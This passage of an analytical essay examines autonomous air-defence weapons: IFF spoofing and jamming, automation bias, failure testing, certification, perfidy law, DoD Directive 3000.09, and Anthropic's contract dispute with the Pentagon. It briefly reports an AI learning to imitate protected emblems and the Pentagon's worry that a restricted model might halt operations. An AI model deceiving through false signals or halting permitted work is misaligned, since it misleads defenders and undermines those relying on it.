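| It gives a valid reply, which 95% of friends and 1 in 100 enemies can do | About 1.1 to 1 |
| Or: it gives a valid reply, which 95% of friends and 1 in 10,000 enemies can do | About 1 to 90 |

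If one enemy in 100 can give a valid reply, the bomber has about a 53% chance of being hostile. Defenders using the carrier's 2% threshold would fire, but those using the area defence's 83% threshold would not. If only one enemy in 10,000 can, the chance falls to 1.1%, and even the carrier's defenders would hold their fire, because the false reply would outweigh all the other evidence.

Training is likely to produce something like the second figure unless designers prevent it. Recordings from exercises and peacetime patrols probably include no enemy that gave a valid reply. In that data, a valid reply would almost perfectly indicate who was friendly, much like the colour of the ground in the tank pictures, so training would give it great weight. The trained network might take in dozens of measurements and still treat a replying bomber exactly as the sample rule does. To avoid this, designers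 would have to add examples of false replies and decide how common to make them, which means guessing how often an enemy will succeed in faking one.

Combining evidence helps more when the enemy jams a friendly aircraft. With the earlier figures, a silent aircraft has a 51% chance of being hostile. That drops to about 0.05% if it came from near a friendly airfield and has a friendly signature, assuming these clues are as strong as the hostile ones were. Both sets of defenders would spare it. Heavy jamming would lower the figure further. The benefit shrinks if both sides fly the same aircraft, because the signature then doesn't help tell them apart.

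None of this requires learning. A programmer could write the odds in the table as ordinary rules, and an inspector could then find the figure of 1 in 10,000 and ask where it came from. A network would spread the same assumption across a huge number of weights, with no line about transponders to inspect. Maaike Verbruggen, a researcher interviewed by Popular Science, asks how a soldier can judge a machine's recommendation without knowing why the machine made it. Learning may still be worth using for pictures and radar signatures, despite being harder to inspect, because nobody can write good rules for them by hand, but it is harder to justify for deciding how much to trust a reply.

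Learned systems that analyse radio signals are also vulnerable to adversarial patterns. *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025) reports what it calls the first physical attack on detectors that turn drones' radio signals into images and recognise them with a neural network. These detectors don't check encrypted replies, so the attack would not break Mode 5, but it could matter for a weapon that uses an aircraft's other emissions to check whether the aircraft's reply is plausible.

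Testers can estimate how heavily a network relies on the friend-or-foe reply without reading its weights. They can switch the reply from missing to valid in a simulated track, keep everything else the same, and see how far the score moves. If it moves from almost certainly hostile to almost certainly friendly, the other evidence has little effect. They would need to repeat this for many kinds of track, because the reply may carry more weight in some than in others. An enemy who captured one of the weapons could run the same test.

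## What can a human supervisor add, and what else limits the damage?

A supervisor can correct a weapon only if she has time to find out that it is wrong. When a missile flies low towards a ship, the curve of the earth limits that time, because the radar cannot detect the missile until it comes over the horizon. Engineers often estimate the distance to the radar horizon like this:

*d = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)*

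Here *d* is in kilometres, and *h₁* and *h₂* are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. With the radar at 20 metres and the missile at 5 metres, the distance is about 28 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that in about 92 seconds. At 900 metres a second, it takes about 31 seconds.

The supervisor gets only part of this time. Suppose the radar needs ten seconds to establish a track, and the crew wants to destroy the missile at least three kilometres from the ship with an interceptor that averages 900 metres a second. She then has just over a minute to decide on the slower missile and about 14 seconds for the faster one. If four of the faster missiles appear together, she has less than four seconds for each.

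She might call another ship or compare the track with a list of returning aircraft if she had a minute, but in 14 seconds she can only read her screen and perhaps ask one question. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, writes in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that even a fully attentive person takes about half a second to see a problem and act. That delay uses little of the 14 seconds, but identifying the track takes much longer.

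A higher radar gives more warning. From an aircraft at 3,000 metres, the horizon for the same missile is about 235 kilometres away, which leaves 13 minutes at the slower speed and more than four at the faster. But a force has to keep the aircraft flying and its radar working.

Short-range weapons leave even less time. The Office of Technology Assessment found that in air defence training, the crews of the shortest-range weapons misidentified aircraft most often. The crew of a Vulcan anti-aircraft gun could not engage a jet until it was almost overhead, so they had to choose at once between firing and possibly being hit. People who supervise newer weapons can also feel rushed. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* (2025) cites research in which the controllers of some existing systems felt outpaced and overwhelmed. It also warns that a pilot choosing from a machine's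 list of targets might not notice an airliner on it.

### When people follow wrong advice

Even with enough time, a supervisor may not question the machine. The tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt is called automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised five times. They then identified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, they received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

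People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. They changed their answers after its advice 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16% for those with the most. People who had got every practice round right changed their answers 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had got every round wrong.

Changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. Participants also had good reason to listen to advice, since on average they had identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, hardly better than chance.

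Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Judging by the number of trials, these are probably shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether right or wrong. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI.

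Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably includes trials in which the participant's first answer was already right and needed no change, so it is poor evidence of distrust in the machine.

The cadets did better than the civilians, but it is unclear why. West Point teaches them about AI, but they also volunteered for the study and took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Trusting a well-tested system more is usually sensible, but it wouldn't protect them from spoofing, because a weapon's test record doesn't show whether an enemy is feeding it false signals.

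The results for wrong advice also leave out the harder rounds, in which one of the three identifying features was completely hidden. Kahn and colleagues excluded these rounds because participants could not check the advice themselves. A supervisor whose only evidence is a missing IFF reply is in a similar position.

People deferred to the machine far more often in an experiment that left them little to check. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave 135 people a simulated drone mission. Each participant saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random, and the participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

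In Holbrook and colleagues' study, participants' first identifications were right 72.1% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed 58.3% of their identifications, and their accuracy fell to 53.8%. The robot had told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen. The researchers never said which answers had been right, so participants could not discover that the robot's advice was worthless, and a weapon's supervisor may not discover bad advice in time either.

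Expertise only partly protects supervisors from following a machine's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With a wrong suggestion, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, even though they could all see the images themselves. An enemy could exploit the same kind of trust by leaving a weapon alone for months, so that its crew sees it identify every track correctly, and deceiving it only on the day of an attack.

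Tiredness may make people worse at judging their own mistakes. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025), a study of undersea threat detection, software that pointed out possible targets did not improve people's performance when they were alert. When they were tired, they became more confident in their false alarms. This is a problem for any safeguard that relies on a supervisor to step in when she feels unsure.

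### A supervisor with her own evidence

Artillery crews often fire at targets they cannot see. A forward observer identifies the target by radio, and the Office of Technology Assessment notes that the crew accepts the identification with no means of confirming it. A supervisor whose screen shows only "hostile" depends on the weapon in the same way. Showing her the reason for the label helps a little, because she would know if it rests on a missing friend-or-foe reply. She still needs her own evidence from a source that jamming doesn't affect.

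The Office of Technology Assessment made a similar point about identification equipment. It judged that a system that is right 90% of the time is good enough as a last check on top of existing procedures, but would be disastrous as a replacement for them. Suppose a force meets friendly aircraft 1,000 times, and its existing procedures would wrongly allow it to fire on 20 of them:

| What the force relies on | Friends it fires on |
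|---|---|
| Existing procedures alone | 20 |
| Existing procedures and a 90% check that fails independently | 2 |
| Existing procedures and a 90% check that fails on the same 20 aircraft | 20 |
| The 90% check alone | 100 |

The same equipment cuts the losses to a tenth in one case and multiplies them by five in another. A human supervisor can be the extra check, but how much she adds depends on whether she makes the same mistakes as the weapon. If she sees only its conclusion, she will tend to be wrong about the same 20 aircraft. Armies may also move from the situation in the second row to that in the last without deciding to, because if the new check seems to work, commanders may cut training or staff for the old procedures, as the US Army did with its Patriot crews after 1991.

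A supervisor can also veto correct shots. If she vetoes one in 20 of them, one missile gets through on average in a raid of 20. Kahn and colleagues cite the *Vincennes* as a case of people rejecting a machine's correct output. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, says in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) that more autonomy can make the human's job harder. It cites aerospace research in which operators struggled to understand what an automated system was doing when they urgently needed to intervene. It concludes that teaming people with machines is not enough to prevent accidents.

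### How far a failure runs

Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) mainly argues that a supervisor who can't prevent an autonomous weapon's first mistake may still prevent later ones. He accepts that such a weapon may make fewer mistakes than people in normal conditions, but he worries about how much damage it can do between when it starts to fail and when somebody corrects it. That depends on how destructive the weapon is, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can reach and how long the correction takes. Identical weapons will probably share the flaw, so a commander has to add up the damage from all of those in use.

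In an invented example, four batteries begin firing on friendly aircraft because of the same jamming. Each can fire every five seconds and carries 16 missiles, and there are enough aircraft within range to use them all:

| Who can stop the batteries | Wrong shots per battery | Wrong shots in total |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each shot and notices the mistake after the first | 1 | 4 |
| A supervisor stops her battery after 30 seconds | 6 | 24 |
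| Nobody | 16 | 64 |

All four batteries made the same initial mistake in each case. Requiring a person to approve every shot helps here even if she wrongly approves the first, because the weapon must wait for her before firing again. In that time, she may hear a pilot on the radio or see a parachute.

The first row holds only if she notices. If her screen keeps showing hostile tracks and nothing contradicts it, she may approve all 16 shots. The second row may be optimistic too. On the *Gettysburg*, almost five minutes passed without an order to cease fire, while a battery in this example would empty its launchers in 75 seconds.

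Shared flaws do occur in military software. Scharre describes eight F-22 fighters whose computers all shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Testing had not revealed the flaw, even though the date line was well known.

Scharre's argument supports keeping a person in the loop most strongly when a delay does little harm. A drone hunting for parked missile launchers can usually wait ten seconds for approval, while a ship facing the faster missile may not be able to. He also advises armed forces to weigh the danger of runaway weapons against the disadvantages of keeping a human in the loop, and thinks combining people and machines will be better wherever possible.

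### Safeguards that don't depend on noticing

Some safeguards limit the damage even if nobody realises anything is wrong. The simplest is a cap on shots. If each of the four batteries in the example needed a person to renew its permission after every two missiles, they could fire at most eight without a renewal. But an enemy who knows about the cap can first use up a battery's two missiles with two cheap decoys. If renewing permission takes ten seconds and real missiles follow three seconds apart, three of them can arrive during the pause. Commanders could set a higher cap when they expect a heavy raid, but that would allow more wrong shots if they were mistaken about the raid.

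Limits on area and duration reduce the number of wrong targets that a weapon can encounter. A search area with a radius of ten kilometres is 25 times as large as one with a radius of two, so it contains 25 times as many friendly and civilian vehicles if they are spread evenly. A time limit helps because a commander's knowledge of the area goes out of date. She may know that a valley is empty of her own troops at noon but not know who will be there at six. These limits also allow a real target to escape by driving out of the area or waiting until the search ends.

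Limits on the type of target can protect better than an improved IFF system if they rely on something an enemy can't easily fake. Suppose a ship's weapon may fire automatically only at tracks faster than 600 metres a second. No airliner in service flies that fast, so a lost IFF reply alone could not make the weapon attack one. Slower missiles and drones would need a person's approval, and as the earlier calculation showed, a crew might have about a minute to give it. The rule still depends on the radar measuring the speed of a real object, and Patriot's false missile track in 2003 shows that this can go wrong.

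Independent sensors help a weapon the way independent evidence helps a supervisor. A civil IFF query is a poor backup for an encrypted one, because both replies arrive on 1,090 megahertz and one jammer can block both. A thermal camera would be a better second source because radio noise doesn't affect it, though cloud does. But each extra sensor costs money, adds weight and can break down.

The weapon then needs a rule for what to do when its sensors disagree. It could hold its fire, for example when an aircraft gives no valid reply but is following a friendly flight plan. This protects friends whose transponders have failed. But like the area-defence rule, it lets an enemy escape by deceiving just one sensor, perhaps by copying a flight path that friendly aircraft often use. The weapon could refer such cases to a person when there is time, and otherwise follow a default rule.

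All of these safeguards make the weapon fire less often. The Office of Technology Assessment drew a curve of total losses against the strictness of measures to prevent fratricide. As the measures become stricter, losses to friendly fire fall and losses to the enemy rise, so total losses fall at first and then climb. The curve is only a sketch without figures, but it shows why a force that tried to eliminate fratricide altogether might lose more people overall. The level of strictness that minimizes total losses also depends on the situation. In the Gulf War of 1991, many American crews fired quickly on friendly vehicles when they were in no immediate danger themselves, so stricter rules would have put those crews at little additional risk.

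### What 1,000 successful trials prove

Suppose testers fly friendly aircraft towards a weapon 1,000 times and it never fires on one. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is *(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰*, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%.

Even at a rate of 0.3%, a weapon would have attacked 123 friendly aircraft in the roughly 41,000 coalition sorties of the 2003 Iraq war. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in that war. To show with the same confidence that a weapon fails no more than twice in 41,000, testers would need about 61,500 trials without a failure. They could run that many in a simulator, but the result would depend on how well the simulator imitates real radios, radars and pilots.

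Even with more trials, the limit on the failure rate applies only to conditions like those in the test. Suppose the weapon passed all 1,000 trials, but only ten involved jamming and the rest took place on quiet frequencies. Those ten successes show only that its failure rate under jamming is below about 26%. If an enemy can jam the frequency at will, that is the limit that matters to a returning friendly pilot.

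Random trials help estimate how often a weapon fails by chance. To find out how an enemy could make it fail, a force needs testers who try to deceive it, like the Marines who got past DARPA's detector by hiding under a cardboard box. They should know how the weapon works, since an enemy may capture one, and should be free to combine tricks, such as jamming half the friend-or-foe replies, forging one and sending a decoy, all within a minute. They should also try to deceive the crew, because a supervisor who performs well during a known test may perform differently after three quiet weeks.

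A team like this can prove that a weapon is vulnerable but not that it is safe, because an enemy with a year and a captured weapon may find a trick that the team missed in a month. Each correction also requires more testing, since it may create a new weakness. Software on this scale will contain mistakes in any case. Scharre cites estimates that some rigorously tested projects still had 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, the F-35 fighter's more than 20 million lines would contain at least 2,000 errors, though most might never matter.

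### Certifying weapons instead of requiring control

Cummings argues that governments should worry less about keeping a person in control during an attack and more about proving beforehand that a weapon works. She thinks the phrase "meaningful human control", which many supporters of a ban use, has no settled meaning. It could apply to someone who launches a weapon from 4,000 miles away, or to someone who watches it until impact and can call it off. She thinks neither person may have meaningful control when they are under time pressure, with too much information and lives at stake.

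One of her examples is the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which killed three Chinese journalists. An American aircraft dropped satellite-guided bombs on the coordinates it had been given, but the intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the officials who reviewed the target did not catch the mistake. People were in control at every stage and had far more time than an air defence crew has.

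Cummings proposes certification at two levels. First, a senior person would certify both the legitimacy of a target and the conditions under which a weapon may attack it. Second, the makers and the armed forces would have to prove, in objective and rigorous tests, that the weapon identifies such targets and responds to unexpected events better than people do in similar circumstances. The weapon would also need safeguards against hacking. She believes armed forces would be obliged to use a weapon that met this standard. She also wants to end American manufacturers' protection from liability for accidents their weapons cause on the battlefield.

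In 2019, Cummings thought the Tomahawk cruise missile already met the standard for buildings, bridges and other fixed, well-mapped targets. She thought no weapon relying on machine learning met it for moving targets, because programs that recognised an upright school bus or fire engine could fail to recognise one on its side. She therefore wanted people to keep identifying moving targets for the time being. Image recognition has improved since then, but the camouflage tests of 2026 show that detectors can still lose much of their accuracy when targets look unfamiliar.

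Her proposal has advantages over a rule that only requires someone to be present. People would make the main decisions when they have time to think, and somebody would be responsible for showing that the weapon works. Testers could also find out if a supervisor adds nothing by comparing the weapon's results with and without one.

But the Tomahawk is weak evidence for certifying autonomous weapons, because people choose its target before launch. Better certification of the weapon would not have prevented the embassy bombing, since even a perfectly accurate weapon given the same coordinates would have hit the same building. Checking the target more carefully might have prevented it.

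A harder problem is that nobody knows how to carry out the second kind of certification for unforeseen conditions. Cummings herself concedes that engineers don't know how to test learning systems for possible errors or predict when those systems will misidentify something. Certification therefore has the same limit as the 1,000 trials, because an enemy can choose conditions that the certificate doesn't cover. UNIDIR also points out that disasters such as the loss of two space shuttles happened despite careful design, training and backup systems.

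The standard of "better than humans" could also hide shared flaws. Suppose 100 human crews each make a serious mistake on one day in 1,000, independently of one another. Together they make about 100 mistakes over 1,000 days, scattered across the whole period. Now suppose 100 identical weapons never fail alone, but on one day in 2,000 an enemy finds a trick that makes them all fail together. They average 50 mistakes per 1,000 days, so they would pass a test based on the average. But all 100 mistakes happen on the same day, perhaps during the enemy's main attack.

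A certifier could deal with part of this by limiting the damage allowed on the worst day as well as on average, and by testing each weapon with its crew, the number of shots it may fire and its permitted area. The approval would then cover only that way of using the weapon. A commander who doubled the search area or took away the supervisor's second source of information would need a new approval, even if the software had not changed.

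## How much human judgement do law and policy require?

No treaty requires a person to approve each shot an autonomous weapon fires, but the law of armed conflict applies whether a person or a computer launches the attack. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that more than 170 states have joined. The United States, Israel, Iran and India have not joined, but the same basic principles bind them as customary law, which is based on what states do and accept as legally required.

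### Three rules and an unidentified track

Distinction means a force may attack enemy fighters and military objects, but not civilians or civilian objects. If attackers doubt whether a person is a civilian, the Protocol requires them to presume he is. Its presumption about objects covers only those that normally have a civilian use, such as houses and schools. It is hard to apply either presumption to a silent radar track, because the defender doesn't yet know whether it is an airliner or a bomber. States also differ on how much doubt triggers a presumption. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption about persons applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment, and does not override a commander's duty to protect her troops.

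Nobody has expressed this as a percentage. In the earlier example, the ten airliners made up about half of the silent tracks. If all of the silent tracks were inbound and fast, about half of the aircraft a weapon fired on under the sample rule would be civilian. A commander who knew that and switched the weapon on anyway could hardly claim she had tried to tell airliners from bombers. Using the same software could be lawful if she had good reason to think no airliner was within range.

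The rule of distinction protects civilians and other protected people, such as the wounded, but it does not protect a force from its own weapons. In the jamming example, the weapon could shoot down 38 friendly aircraft without breaking this rule. Armed forces deal with fratricide through rules of engagement, safety regulations and military discipline. The law also does not oblige anyone to shoot at an enemy, so a weapon that does not fire on an attacker breaks no rule.

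Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. It can't justify shooting down an airliner, which isn't a lawful target. It matters when the target is military but civilians are nearby. Suppose a drone with a small warhead is heading for an empty runway, and the weapon would hit it over a crowded market. The sample rule doesn't check what is under the track. Software could hold a map of populated areas, but it would also need a measure of how much the runway matters that day. A commander can do this weighing beforehand, for example by letting the weapon fire only over open sea.

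Attackers must also do everything feasible to check that a target is military, and must cancel the attack if it becomes clear that it is not. These duties mainly protect civilians on land. For operations at sea or in the air, the Protocol requires "all reasonable precautions", so the standard is less exact for an airliner over the Gulf than for a bus on a road.

In either setting, a defender's duties depend on how much time she has. Even when a crew has too little time to call another ship, a machine could send a civil query and get an answer in about a millisecond. A weapon that can send this query but doesn't therefore omits an easy precaution.

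The Protocol places its main duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which the Red Cross and many lawyers take to mean people. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon for an hour in a particular area can be the person who decides, even if she never sees the target. On that reading, existing law would require her to have good reason to expect that the weapon will spare civilians there during that hour, but it would not require anyone to approve the shot in the sample rule. The duty to cancel an attack is harder to meet when nobody is watching, because the software would have to detect that its target was civilian.

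### False replies, airline codes and medical signals

The law allows many forms of deception, including ruses such as camouflage, decoys and false radio messages, but it does not allow perfidy. *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, sets out the Protocol's definition. An attacker commits perfidy by leading adversaries to believe that they are entitled to legal protection, or obliged to give it, with the intention of betraying that trust. The Protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy in this way. States outside the treaty, such as the United States and Israel, dispute which of those harms count.

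A false IFF reply is probably a lawful ruse. A defender spares her own aircraft because they are on her side, not because international law requires it, so an enemy who imitates one isn't exploiting her trust in the law. The US Army's 1956 manual on land warfare listed using the enemy's signals and passwords among lawful ruses.

A separate rule in the Protocol limits the use of an enemy's flags, emblems, insignia and uniforms. Jonathan Kwik and Adriaan Wiese discuss it in the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), which concerns software that defends computer networks. Read narrowly, the rule bans using these signs to support an attack, and a broader reading also bans using them to protect military operations. If an IFF code counted as an emblem, a bomber that sent the enemy's code on its attack run would break the rule on either reading. But the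 rule was written for things people can see, and it would be difficult to apply it to an encrypted radio reply. Sending a false friend signal, the trick that most worries critics, is therefore probably legal, and defenders have to rely on keys and timing checks to stop it.

An enemy who jams the identification replies of returning pilots breaks no rule on deception, because jamming involves no false claim. He may still breach his own duty to take precautions for civilians, since airliners reply on the same frequency and his jammer could block their replies too.

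A civilian transponder code is different, because feigning civilian status to kill, injure or capture is one of the Protocol's own examples of perfidy. White, Kwik and Velenczei (2026) say that a pilot who broadcasts protected signals to fool an air defence system during a lethal bombing run already falls under the ban. Answering in a civil mode is weaker evidence of perfidy, since military aircraft also use those modes to communicate with air traffic control. Sending the identity of a scheduled airline flight is a much clearer claim to civilian status. If a bomber's crew does so only to get home and attacks nobody, the trick may be lawful. Kwik and Wiese compare a purely defensive civilian disguise to camouflage.

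Medical signals have the strongest protection. The Protocol's technical annex allows states to reserve a transponder code for medical aircraft, and an attacker who sends such a code in order to kill commits perfidy. According to the Lieber Institute's article on network defence, misusing a protected medical signal is unlawful even if nobody believes the signal and no attack follows. Sending a false distress signal before a lethal attack is also perfidy under the 1994 San Remo Manual, an expert restatement of the law of war at sea.

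The sample rule does not check for civilian or medical signals. A genuine medical jet that was inbound and fast would come under fire because it could not give a military reply. To comply with the law, a designer might add a condition like this:

*If a track is inbound, fast, gives no valid friendly reply and gives no civilian or medical signal, engage.*

A rule against firing on aircraft that transmit a medical code protects medical jets, but it also protects a bomber whose crew is willing to commit a war crime by faking the code. Requiring a person to approve the shot would not solve this problem, because that person would see the same code on the screen.

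### Can a machine be betrayed?

White and his colleagues imagine a convoy that sends humanitarian transponder codes. An AI surveillance system classifies the convoy as medical and a second system withholds fire, without any human defender seeing the signal and believing it. The convoy's vehicles turn out to be uncrewed, and they release armed drones that kill some of the defenders.

On a strict reading, using a false protective signal to deceive an autonomous system isn't perfidy, because the Protocol refers to inviting an adversary's confidence and leading him to believe something, and a computer that adds up probabilities has no beliefs. On a functional reading, which White and his colleagues prefer, the defending system relied on the signal because it responded by holding fire, as the law requires. They argue that the ban exists to keep protective signals trustworthy. If attackers could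 lawfully exploit machines that respect those signals, armies would be tempted to build machines that ignore them.

That is a good argument about the purpose of the rule, but it may not be enough to convict anyone. International criminal courts are supposed to interpret crimes strictly and resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused, so a defence lawyer would stress the word "believe". No court seems to have decided the point. Oddly, the strict reading would also mean that the defenders weakened their own legal protection by removing a human supervisor, because the attack would clearly have been perfidy if he had seen the convoy's code and withheld fire.

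The separate rule against misusing medical signals avoids part of this dispute because it applies whether or not anyone is deceived. It would cover the convoy if the convoy's codes counted as protected signals, but it would not cover a bomber posing as an ordinary airliner.

An attacker might also broadcast what sounds like random noise but makes the defender's network detect a medical convoy, much as the printed patterns on car roofs affected vehicle detectors. White and his colleagues would still call this perfidy if the attacker designed the noise for that purpose. Proving that purpose could be hard, because a government might say that its software had discovered the trick by itself.

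Kwik and Wiese think a program rewarded for reducing attacks on its network might learn that attackers tend to leave Red Cross systems alone, and start imitating one. It is unclear who would be guilty of perfidy, which requires intent, but they conclude that the imitation would still be unlawful misuse of the emblem, even if the operators did not know about it. They suggest that designers forbid such disguises during training, and that protected organisations adopt signs that are hard to forge. The Red Cross has developed a digital emblem with a cryptographic certificate, which a NATO cyber defence exercise has tested. It is meant for computer networks, but it addresses the same problem as an encrypted IFF reply.

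### What the Pentagon's directive asks for

American policy is more specific about autonomous weapons than the treaties are. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate". Just Security reports that in 2016 American diplomats described the phrase as deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the weapon's surroundings. Operators need not be in constant control, because the judgement can come when someone chooses the target type, sets the area or switches the weapon on.

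The directive puts more weight on who approves the weapon. Before formal development, an autonomous weapon needs approval from the under secretaries for policy and for research and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the armed forces field it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary who oversees acquisition. Several kinds of weapon are exempt, including supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or occupied bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided that they engage "materiel targets", meaning objects such as missiles and presumably aircraft.

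Applied to the sample rule, the directive gives these results:

| Where the rule runs | Senior review? | Must a person approve each shot? |
|---|---|---|
| On a crewed warship, against sudden attacks, with an operator who can stop it | No | No |
| On the same ship with nobody supervising | Yes, twice | No |
| On a drone that searches for aircraft by itself | Yes, twice | No |
| On a weapon that can engage only targets an operator has selected | No | A person must select the target or group |

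The warship's weapon faces the lightest requirements, although it is the one most likely to meet returning friendly pilots. That makes some sense, because a ship under missile attack has no time for people to confer. The weapon still has to pass the ordinary approval process and realistic tests. Under the directive, designers must also make a weapon stop or ask an operator if it can't complete an engagement as the commander intended. That would not help a pilot whose reply the enemy has jammed, because the weapon would have no sign that anything was wrong.

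The last row depends on what counts as a group. The directive allows an operator of a semi-autonomous weapon to select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security describes a commander who sends a swarm of drones after a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one, or whether that would count as selecting new targets. The same question would arise if an operator approved an attack on four aircraft that then separated and mixed with others.

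Critics think the procedure is too loose. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* objects that neither this version of the directive nor the one before it explains "appropriate", and that senior officials can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". Such a need is most likely to arise in wartime, when an enemy also has the most reason to look for tricks that a review might have caught. The directive is also a policy rather than a law, so the Pentagon can rewrite it.

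The White House's June memorandum set a deadline of 3 September 2026 for a revision and called for yearly reviews after that. By late November the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version.

The US military had already revised a related document, its targeting doctrine, in April 2026 without announcing the change, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new text describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That statement is hard to reconcile with Phalanx or Patriot's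 automatic mode, unless the official did not count such older software as AI.

Written policy also has to reach the people building the weapons. In October 2026, the GAO published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The office that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but the answers about monitoring still matter because monitoring is the directive's main protection against a trick nobody thought of during testing.

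### Anthropic's two conditions

In early 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, tried to set a stricter limit than the directive does. It wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. Hegseth replied that the company must allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When the talks failed, he designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Anthropic sued.

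The company said it set the weapons condition because AI is not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons. It also said that domestic spying violates fundamental rights. Trump and Hegseth accused it of endangering American lives through ideological posturing. The Pentagon's more practical legal argument was that a model with built-in restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and make a military operation fail.

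The courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one and blocked the wider ban, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority did not question Anthropic's motives, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

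As a result, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other federal agencies may still use it. Anthropic said after the ruling that it was considering further review, including by the full appeals court. No later development appears to be public.

The dispute was over who may require a person to approve a weapon's shots, and neither ruling settles whether such approval is required. The White House has since taken the Pentagon's side in general terms. Under its memorandum, agencies must make sure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that the armed forces depend on, unless the government knows and approves. Anthropic's condition would have kept Claude out of a weapon that ran the sample rule with nobody in the loop. It is less clear whether the condition would have covered a weapon with a supervisor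 who could stop it. In any case, the sample rule has only three conditions, so the Navy could run it on a computer from the 1970s, without a language model.

Both sides had valid concerns about reliability. Anthropic feared that a weapon would attack the wrong target, and the Pentagon feared that it would not work when needed.

### What the Red Cross, campaigners and other governments want

The Red Cross and the governments that oppose a new treaty agree that people should keep some control over the use of force. They disagree about how much, and whether new law should require it. Several of the governments' positions date from before the 2026 talks:

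| Who | What they ask for | Must a person approve the shot in the sample rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Red Cross | A ban on unpredictable weapons and on those that target people, with limits on the rest | No, but someone should supervise and be able to stop it |
| Campaigners | "Meaningful human control" over attacks | Only on the strictest reading |
| Britain (2022) | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | No |
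| China (2022) | A ban on a narrow class of weapons that nobody can control or stop | No |
| Russia | Existing law, with each state choosing its own form of human control | No |
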